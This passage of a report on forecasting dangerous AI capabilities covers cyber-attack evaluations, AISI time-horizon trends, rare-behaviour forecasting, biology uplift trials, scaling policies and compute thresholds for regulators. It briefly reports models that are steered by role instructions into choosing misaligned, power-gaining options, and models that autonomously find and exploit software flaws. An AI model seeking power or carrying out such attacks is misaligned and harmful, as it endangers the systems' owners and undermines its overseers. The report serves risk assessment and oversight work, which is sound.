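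Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. Suppose 31 steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time. The average is 96%, which would suggest a completion rate of 29%, but the true rate is 7%. Retries can raise the completion rate. If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can retry each failed step once, its success per step rises to 99% and its completion rate rises from 3% to 72%. A forecaster therefore needs to know which step is hardest and whether the agent can recover from mistakes. AISI also records the average number of steps completed, which can rise well before any model finishes the attack.

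### What general loss misses

Detailed knowledge of biological threats makes up a tiny part of a model's training text. O'Brien and colleagues used this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for models whose parameters anyone can download. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data. The resulting models knew less about the subject, but their general performance hardly changed.

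Filtering a subject out of the training data is a problem for any forecast of a biological hazard based on general loss. Suppose one in 10,000 tokens of the held-out text concerns the filtered subject, and filtering raises the loss on those tokens by one nat. The average loss would rise by 0.0001 nats, a tenth of the difference that Luo and colleagues found between runs with different random seeds. Nobody could detect the filtering from the loss curve, or detect that a developer had added a small amount of specialist text that makes the model more dangerous.

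A developer can reduce the problem by measuring loss separately on held-out text about the hazard, as it would on a benchmark's correct answers. Even then, a model's low score may rise if the finished version has a search tool, because the model may be able to look up facts it never learned.

General loss is probably a better guide to cyber ability. Finding and exploiting software flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer could not easily filter out one and keep the other. OpenAI's published losses were also measured on code. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a relationship between loss and hazard in one field holds in another.

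### From general capability to a hazard score

One way to forecast a hazard score is to predict a model's general capability and then convert that into a score using data from earlier models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues compared versions of this method with a simpler one that fits an S-curve directly from training compute or release date to the score. The two-step versions start from the same inputs, but first fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general capability, and then an S-curve from that measure to the score.

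They tried two measures of general capability, PC-1 and Elo. PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks, as in the observational scaling laws described earlier. Elo is a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer.

To measure the error, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and used it to predict that group. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for the leading models, in points.

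| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The compute column is relevant to forecasting from loss because Pimpale and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to convert each model's compute into the smallest amount that would reach the same predicted loss. Ranking models by this adjusted figure therefore gives the same order as ranking them by predicted loss. Adjusted compute still forecast less accurately than release date in both two-step methods, probably because release date also reflects better training methods.

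The researchers then applied the method to Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, predicting Elo from release date and then score from Elo. They forecast that by January 2026 agents with simple tools would score 55% and the best agents 66%. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the interval for when agents would match the expert baseline spanned almost eight years.

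Even these intervals may be too narrow. The six benchmarks behind the error figures measure general abilities such as mathematics and following instructions, so the 8-to-20-point errors are not direct evidence about Cybench. Some of the test periods were also only about two months long. The gap between simple and best agents was much smaller on Cybench than on software engineering. The researchers attribute this to how little work had gone into building good agents for Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the same Claude model scored about 33% with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. Similar work on agents for Cybench could have made the forecast of 66% much too low.

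A developer with an unfinished run could replace the release date in the second step with its own forecast of general benchmark scores. That would use what the developer knows about the run, but errors in the loss forecast and in the allowance for post-training would carry through to the hazard score.

### Trends in hazard tests

A forecaster can also extend the trend in hazard test results directly, without first forecasting general capability. AISI is well placed to do this because it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It measures a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

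In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The table shows how much the revision matters for a model with a 16-minute horizon, which is AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | After two years | Time to reach eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours | 39 months |
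| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours | 23 months |

Two new models then far exceeded both trends. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. These results were published less than a year after the release of Sonnet 4.5. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

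AISI had checked how much the February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results on software tasks implied a similar figure of 4.2 months. The leave-one-out check tests whether the past trend is stable, not whether the next model will follow it. A forecaster who treated AISI's range as a prediction interval would have been badly wrong within a few months.

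The suite also had too few difficult tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how quickly the new models' reliability would fall on longer ones. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Keeping the limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. In the cyber ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably have kept improving beyond that.

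Results on the ranges were broadly similar. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved a range that no model had solved before in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, those completion rates would correspond to 98.4% and 96.3% success per step, a difference of only about 2 points. The networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models already had access at the start, so these results do not show what either model could do against a well-defended company.

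Forecasters who only extend a trend treat the next model as a typical step and ignore what the developer knows about the run in progress. OpenAI's loss began to fall unusually fast in early 2026, and GPT-5.5 appeared during that decline. A forecaster who had seen the losses would have had some reason to expect a result above the trend. This is only one case, though, and Mythos Preview has no published losses for comparison.

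### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions. A model can therefore pass every safety test and still give someone dangerous information after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a small test.

The first step is to measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Like PassUntil, which measures low success rates through repeated attempts, this method distinguishes between results that an ordinary test would record as zero.

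The largest probabilities matter most. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) = k × n^(−c)

where k and c come from a fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula has the same shape as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, with the number of queries in place of compute.

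Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability Q above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The corresponding values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 6.1 and 4.1. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of e^(−4.1), or about 1.7%. If the measured probability at one in 1,000 had been twice as high, the forecast would be 3.9%, so chance variation in a few test queries has a large effect on the forecast.

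A behaviour can also become likely over many queries, even if each one is unlikely to produce it. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

To test the method on Claude models, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 queries and predicted the results for up to 90,000, or 500,000 for the combined risk. They also tested 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned the model different roles, to see which would lead it to choose misaligned actions, such as gaining power, in multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to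 the transformed probabilities of all the test queries, instead of only the highest probabilities.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query on dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance that any answer matches a harmful text (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of role instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

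The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, assuming both figures cover the same forecasts. Most forecasts are therefore useful, but a minority are wrong by a factor of several thousand. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the extreme-value method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

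Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful text, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for useful information. In three cases out of four, the method correctly predicted whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. Sampling whole answers takes a lot of compute, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes reducing it by steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering.

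Jones's team assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when a request fails, and users find new purposes for a model as it improves. The main tests also extrapolated by at most about a thousandfold, while a released model may receive millions of times as many queries as a test contains.

The method is also limited for unfinished runs because it predicts what an existing model will do when many more people use it, not what the model will do after more training. A developer could apply it to a recent checkpoint, but would still need to know how the elicitation probabilities change as the loss falls, which Jones and colleagues did not study.

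| Method | Data needed | Can it use a loss forecast? | Evidence on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability to hazard score | Hazard scores of earlier models | Yes, through predicted general scores | 8 to 20 points, on general benchmarks only |
| Trend in hazard tests | Repeated tests of leading models | No | Doubling time fell from 8 to 4.7 months, and the next models still beat it |
| Extreme-value forecast | A model to query | No | Within a factor of ten in 72% of forecasts of the highest probability |

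### From test scores to real-world harm

The harm a model can do depends partly on who uses it. An expert may learn nothing from an answer that would save a beginner weeks, and acting on some answers may take expertise that a beginner lacks. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from a model "uplift", and measure it by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

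On computer-based tasks, the uplift for beginners can be large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with a model. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.5 times higher. Novices with a model often did as well as human experts or better. The exception was a long-form virology test, where novices without a model scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53).

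Hong and colleagues found no such gain in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. The two groups had almost the same laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without.

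The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the models. Each group had about 76 people, with about four successes among those who used a model and five among those who did not. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points worse with a model to 6 points better, so the result is compatible with a model nearly doubling the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

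Other laboratory evidence conflicts with Hong's trial. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure. AISI also found in internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The results may differ from Hong's partly because writing a feasible protocol is different from carrying it out. The people, tasks and models may also have differed.

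A forecaster who had correctly predicted a threefold gain on computer-based biology questions would therefore not have known the result of the laboratory trial. Forecasting uplift from loss would require laboratory trials with several models of different ability, and each trial takes many people and weeks. Cyber hazards are somewhat easier to forecast, because an agent can carry out the attack itself and a test can measure the outcome directly.

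### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development, and not only before release, for models that reach the Critical level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

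OpenAI based the announcement on tests of the model, not on a forecast from loss or compute. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert judgement and internal evaluations from the previous few days. The company had reached its conclusion the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the same account. OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

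By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

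With only 20 problems, a measured success rate of 50% would have a standard error of 11 points, so the new test could not measure Astra's ability precisely. Precision was unnecessary, because a few successful attacks on well-protected systems are strong evidence that a model can carry them out, whatever its average score. Showing that a model cannot do so is much harder, because a failure may only mean that the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time. This is why OpenAI could say within days that it was unable to rule out the capability but needed more than three weeks to confirm it.

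The tests came late for a threshold that requires safeguards during development. On 7 August OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its new security controls and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. A good forecast would have let it make those changes before the model had the ability. OpenAI had done something like this in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the lower "High" threshold in biology. It did not link cyber abilities to a loss below 0.8 until months after the Astra tests, so that link is not a successful forecast.

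### Testing triggered by effective compute

Even a rough forecast can help a developer decide when to run hazard tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required comprehensive testing whenever a model became "notably more capable" than the last one tested this way. The policy defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and agent software.

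Effective compute accounts for both the amount of training compute and improvements in training methods. A model has K times the effective compute of a baseline if it performs on relevant tasks as well as the baseline would have with K times its training compute. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.7. A fourfold increase then multiplies it by 0.81. If the baseline has a reducible loss of 0.50, the next model triggers the tests when its reducible loss reaches about 0.40, whether the improvement comes from more compute or better methods.

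The calculation depends on the irreducible loss, which scaling laws estimate poorly. If the true irreducible loss is 0.1 higher than assumed, the baseline's reducible loss is 0.40 and the new model's is 0.30. At the same rate of improvement, the new model then has six times the baseline's effective compute, so the tests should have started earlier. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on text relevant to the hazards, such as code and science, and called the best method an open research question.

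The policy also applied to unfinished runs. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, the company would monitor later models during pretraining and pause any that reached the same effective compute. Anthropic would have had to allow for the learning rate's effect on these partial-run measurements, for example with a decay branch, to avoid pausing too late.

Anthropic used the six-month rule for improvements after pretraining because it had no way to measure them in effective compute. Six months between tests is long enough for AISI's cyber horizon to grow by a factor of 2.4 if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI also got stronger results from a later version of Mythos Preview than from an earlier one, and noted that large gains don't always require a new model release. A trigger based on pretraining alone could miss such a gain.

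Anthropic's policy asked for informal estimates of how a model would score in the next round of tests, but did not use them to replace the tests. The company said it hoped to improve the estimates until it could use them to judge risk. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about an earlier revision, objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether testing was due, and said it should commit to a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who disputed the criticism conceded that earlier tests had significantly underestimated what a model could do, but said the model was far enough below the thresholds for this not to matter.

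Anthropic's rules on when to assess its models no longer include the fourfold trigger. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy still uses a similar idea in its definition of dramatically faster AI progress, where a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency count as a ninefold "effective scaleup".

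The new rules let Anthropic consider post-training and test results, which are not part of a compute trigger. However, a developer can estimate before a training run starts when the run will reach four times the effective compute of an earlier model, and can schedule tests and security work for that point. A rule based on the company's judgement of a model's capability gives less notice, because someone usually has to test the model first.

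## What a regulator can infer without access to the model

A regulator that receives figures about a training run, but not the model, depends on the developer for the measurements and for an explanation of how it made them. The table shows what the regulator could estimate at four levels of disclosure. Each row adds to the figures in the rows above it.

| Figures received | What the regulator can estimate | Rough precision | What stays unknown |
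|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Whether the run is large by current standards | Loss uncertain by up to 0.07 nats for each year's difference in methods | Data, methods, post-training |
| Loss curve | Whether the model is still improving, and how fast | Good for the trend, useless for comparison with other models | What the loss measures, and how far it will drop at the end |
| Evaluation text, tokenizer, learning-rate schedule | Final loss, on a scale shared with some other models | About 0.02 to 0.04 nats | Later changes to the recipe, and all abilities |
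| Small runs and past forecasts | Final loss with a tested prediction interval, and some benchmark scores of the base model | About 0.01 to 0.03 nats, and a few points on the easier benchmarks | Post-training, inference compute, hazardous capabilities |

### Compute alone

Compute is the easiest of these figures to verify because large runs need a lot of hardware. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 236,000 H100 chips for 100 days, assuming each chip performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the rate implied by the EU's worked example. A developer could hardly hide that from its chip supplier or electricity company. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 2,400 chips for the same period.

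In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using compute as a first filter. Compute correlates with capability and risk, developers can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small developers, who would struggle most with the paperwork. Heim and Koessler want a threshold to trigger notification and closer scrutiny, such as model evaluations. They don't claim that compute measures danger, and they want the results of that scrutiny to determine what safeguards a developer needs.

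In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that compute thresholds as governments have written them are likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She gives the example of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon within a year. By the usual estimate (6 × parameters × training tokens), Llama 3 took about a fifth as much compute to train. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

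Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than it seems, since none of them would let compute alone decide how to treat a model. They differ over how many dangerous models will fall below the compute threshold. Developments since 2024 mostly support Hooker's view on prediction, but they don't undermine Heim and Koessler's narrower use of compute.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, a regulator ranking OpenAI's models by training compute would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor. A threshold set just below GPT-4.5's compute might have missed GPT-5.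 California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP now includes compute spent on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the ranking can still be wrong because post-training can add a lot of ability with little compute.

As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold also corresponds to more capable models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

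| Halving time | Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed for the same loss after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

After only three years, the highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of 25. Whether to raise or lower the threshold also depends on its purpose. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping with a known kind of attack, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. At the middle rate, it would soon fall to the 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, an openly documented university project. If the concern is abilities that no model has yet shown, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest runs, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

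The same uncertainty limits any estimate of loss from compute. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.80, the irreducible loss is 0.50, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part by 0.7. A developer whose methods are a year ahead would get a loss between 0.03 and 0.07 lower from the same compute. On OpenAI's scale, 0.07 is almost the full gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Compute with a loss curve

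A loss curve shows whether extra compute is still improving the model. If a developer reports a loss of 0.84 at 10²⁶ FLOP and 0.80 at 4 × 10²⁶, the regulator can infer that another fourfold increase in compute would probably lower the loss by a little less than 0.04. The regulator can also look for abrupt drops in the curve and ask what caused them.

A regulator without access to the model cannot tell from a loss of 0.80 how good the model is. The largest *K2-Horizon* model ended pretraining at a loss of 0.98, and GPT-3.5 has a loss of 0.99 on OpenAI's code. These losses were measured on different text with different tokenizers, so their similarity is not evidence that the two models are alike. The regulator would also not know whether 0.80 was a training loss or a held-out loss.

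An abrupt drop in loss is just as ambiguous, because the developer may have lowered the learning rate, switched to better data, or let some of the evaluation text into the training set. Without knowing which happened, a regulator can use the curve mainly to decide what to ask next.

### With the evaluation text, tokenizer and schedule

Now suppose the developer measured those losses on OpenAI's evaluation set with OpenAI's tokenizer, and plans to stop at 10²⁷ FLOP. With an assumed irreducible loss of 0.50, the reducible loss fell from 0.34 to 0.30 while compute quadrupled. The exponent is

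η = ln(0.34 ÷ 0.30) ÷ ln 4 = 0.090

The remaining compute is a further factor of 2.5, so the forecast is

0.50 + 0.30 × 2.5^(−0.090) = 0.776

If the irreducible loss is 0.70, the reducible loss fell from 0.14 to 0.10, which gives an exponent of 0.243 and a forecast loss of 0.780. Model size is fixed within a single run, so the irreducible loss here includes the loss due to the model's limited size. Uncertainty about its value hardly affects this forecast because the full run will use only 2.5 times the compute used so far. It would matter much more if the full run used a hundred times as much.

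Rounding the loss readings to two decimal places affects the forecast more. With an irreducible loss of 0.50, the forecast would be 0.766 if the true readings were 0.845 and 0.795, and 0.787 if they were 0.835 and 0.805. A regulator should therefore ask for at least three decimal places.

Not knowing the learning-rate schedule could change the forecast by as much as 0.04, ten times the effect of not knowing the irreducible loss. If the developer took both readings at the peak rate, the final decay will lower the loss further. Assuming a drop of 0.02 to 0.04, the final loss would be between 0.736 and 0.760. If the readings came from decay branches, they already include this drop, and the forecast stays near 0.78.

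Even the lower range tells the regulator little about cyber capability. OpenAI associates losses below 0.8 with major cyber abilities, so a forecast of 0.75 is a reason to test. It is a poor basis for predicting the result. To see why, suppose the success rate on some long cyber task follows

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(40 × (L − L₀)))

where L₀ is the loss at which the finished model would succeed half the time. At a loss of 0.75, the success rate is 12% if L₀ is 0.70 and 94% if L₀ is 0.82. Nothing in the developer's report helps to choose between those values, because L₀ depends on post-training, tools and inference compute. Improving the loss forecast from ±0.012 to ±0.001 would leave nearly all of this uncertainty in place.

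GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses but appear to differ greatly in cyber capability. GPT-5.5 can sometimes complete AISI's 32-step attack, whereas even Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months after GPT-4.5, had a cyber time horizon of only 16 minutes.

Loss on code is even less informative about biological capability. To forecast that capability, a regulator would need a separate loss on biological text and, preferably, test scores from earlier models.

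### With the small runs and past forecasts

The developer's small runs let the regulator make a second forecast that doesn't depend on the unfinished run's curve. If the two forecasts disagree by more than their likely errors, the large run differs in some way from the recipe, and the regulator can ask how. The regulator can also refit the scaling law, which is how outsiders found the mistakes in the Chinchilla constants.

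To judge a forecast, a regulator needs data from all the small runs, including those the developer left out of the fit. Gadre's team reported training 435 models in the course of choosing five for its forecasts. A developer that did the same but disclosed only the five could make a lucky fit look like a dependable method.

A regulator can use the errors of past forecasts to judge how much to trust the next one. Suppose those errors had a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. With ten past forecasts, a 95% prediction interval for the next error is about ±0.024 nats. With only three, it is ±0.050 nats, because three errors give a poor estimate of how large errors can get. Frontier developers train few very large models, so most of the record will come from smaller runs, which are easier to predict.

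At this level, the regulator can also forecast some of the base model's benchmark scores, but probably no more accurately than the model-ladder study, which used the same information and made large errors on half of its benchmarks. No comparable track record exists for forecasting hazard scores from loss.

### How honest figures mislead and selective ones could

A developer can bias a report without falsifying anything. It will prefer to report a low loss if it wants to impress investors, and a high one if it faces a limit on loss. As discussed above, the choice of tokenizer is one way to raise the reported loss.

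The simplest way to bias the reported figure is to choose the evaluation text after seeing the results. Suppose a developer measures its model on ten held-out sets, and the adjusted results differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. Reporting the highest result would raise the figure by about 0.03 nats on average. A developer can also do this unintentionally, by dropping a set that looks faulty because its result is surprising.

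Test data can also leak into the training set, which lowers the measured loss. If 5% of the evaluation text appears in the training data, and the model's loss on that part is 0.20 instead of 0.80, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.77. Web text contains many copies and near-copies, so this can happen even when a developer removes exact duplicates. Using text written after the developer finished collecting its training data avoids most of the problem. A regulator could commission new text, keep it private, and have the developer run the model on it under supervision.

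Late changes to the data are harder to guard against. A developer may honestly report its planned mix at 40% of the run, then decide at 80% to finish training on better text. The gain in capability can be large, as it was for Puro-2B. A forecast must therefore specify the training recipe it assumes, and a developer that changes the recipe should have to file a new forecast.

Leaving post-training out of a developer's compute report probably distorts a regulator's forecast more than any other omission. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) compared the gains from techniques such as fine-tuning, prompting and tools with the gains from more training compute. Most techniques matched the gain from more than five times the compute, and some from more than twenty times, usually for under 1% of the original training cost. These gains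 were measured on particular benchmarks and don't simply multiply when techniques are combined. Still, a report could accurately account for 99% of a developer's compute and omit the work that most affects what the finished model can do.

The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning isn't fixed either, and OpenAI concedes that progress in algorithms can blur it. A developer could add worked reasoning late in pretraining or save it for fine-tuning, and end up with similar finished models but different base-model losses.

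### What forecast should trigger direct testing

A forecast doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, provided the regulator can order a test of the model. The right trigger depends on two costs. A false alarm costs F, the money and delay spent testing a model that turns out to be harmless. A miss costs M, the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model untested. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, testing is worthwhile when

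p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a hazardous capability is 100 times as bad as testing a model that lacks it, the regulator should test whenever the probability of the capability is above about 1%. The table gives the highest forecast loss that should trigger a test under this rule, assuming that the capability appears once the final loss falls below 0.74 and that forecast errors follow a normal distribution.

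| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Probability that justifies testing | Trigger with a standard error of 0.015 | Trigger with a standard error of 0.030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 0.760 | 0.780 |
| 100 times | 1% | 0.775 | 0.810 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.786 | 0.833 |

A less precise forecast should trigger testing earlier. This helps a regulator because a developer that withholds its schedule or the data from its small runs would face tests sooner than one that discloses them. The example run, with a forecast of about 0.75, would trigger a test in every case.

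Nobody knows the danger threshold to two decimal places, though. If its standard error is 0.030, the combined standard error is √(0.015² + 0.030²), or 0.034, and with the 100-to-1 ratio the trigger rises to about 0.82. The run in the example had already passed that at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For a frontier run, a forecast will therefore mostly determine when to test, since any plausible ratio already favours testing at some point.

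The calculation assumes that a test would detect a dangerous model and that someone would act on the result. If a test catches only half of dangerous models, the benefit of testing halves, and the probability of danger needed to justify testing roughly doubles. The regulator would also need to keep monitoring models that passed, because later post-training can change the test result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

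METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what an outside examiner can learn from internal figures, though few regulators could expect as much access. Its staff had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. The data, according to METR's description quoted by thezvi, included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. METR also saw historical data on how efficiently Anthropic's methods used compute and data.

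METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any increase was due to AI. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

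The Indian Express reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still have contributed as much each year as before. But a regulator watching only compute would have expected progress to continue at about the old rate. Anthropic's index had been rising by roughly 15 points a year, so the regulator's forecast would have been 13 or 14 points too low after a year.

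The use of AI in research probably caused most of the increase. METR estimated its share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the rate doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

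The estimate of acceleration depends on choices that a regulator would also face. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The estimate also depends on the date at which an analyst divides old progress from new. Anthropic's earlier figures, up to Claude Mythos Preview, showed growth speeding up by 1.86 times with the break at Opus 4.5 and by 4.28 times with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6.

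The index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae also notes METR's concern that growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a more typical earlier rate were 20% higher, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But further automation of research could make the current estimate too low. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in the result.

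Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times with the release of Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models, three of which finished training between July and October. People relying on public scores had less information. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's public index. A regulator that collects figures only at release would see such changes months late.

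Readers of the public report can check much less evidence than METR saw. METR's report was originally about 100 pages long, and thezvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also refused a small number of data requests. METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another analyst with the same data might therefore have reached a different estimate, and the public can't tell how large the difference might have been.

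Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against giving it to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would have to protect it from theft.

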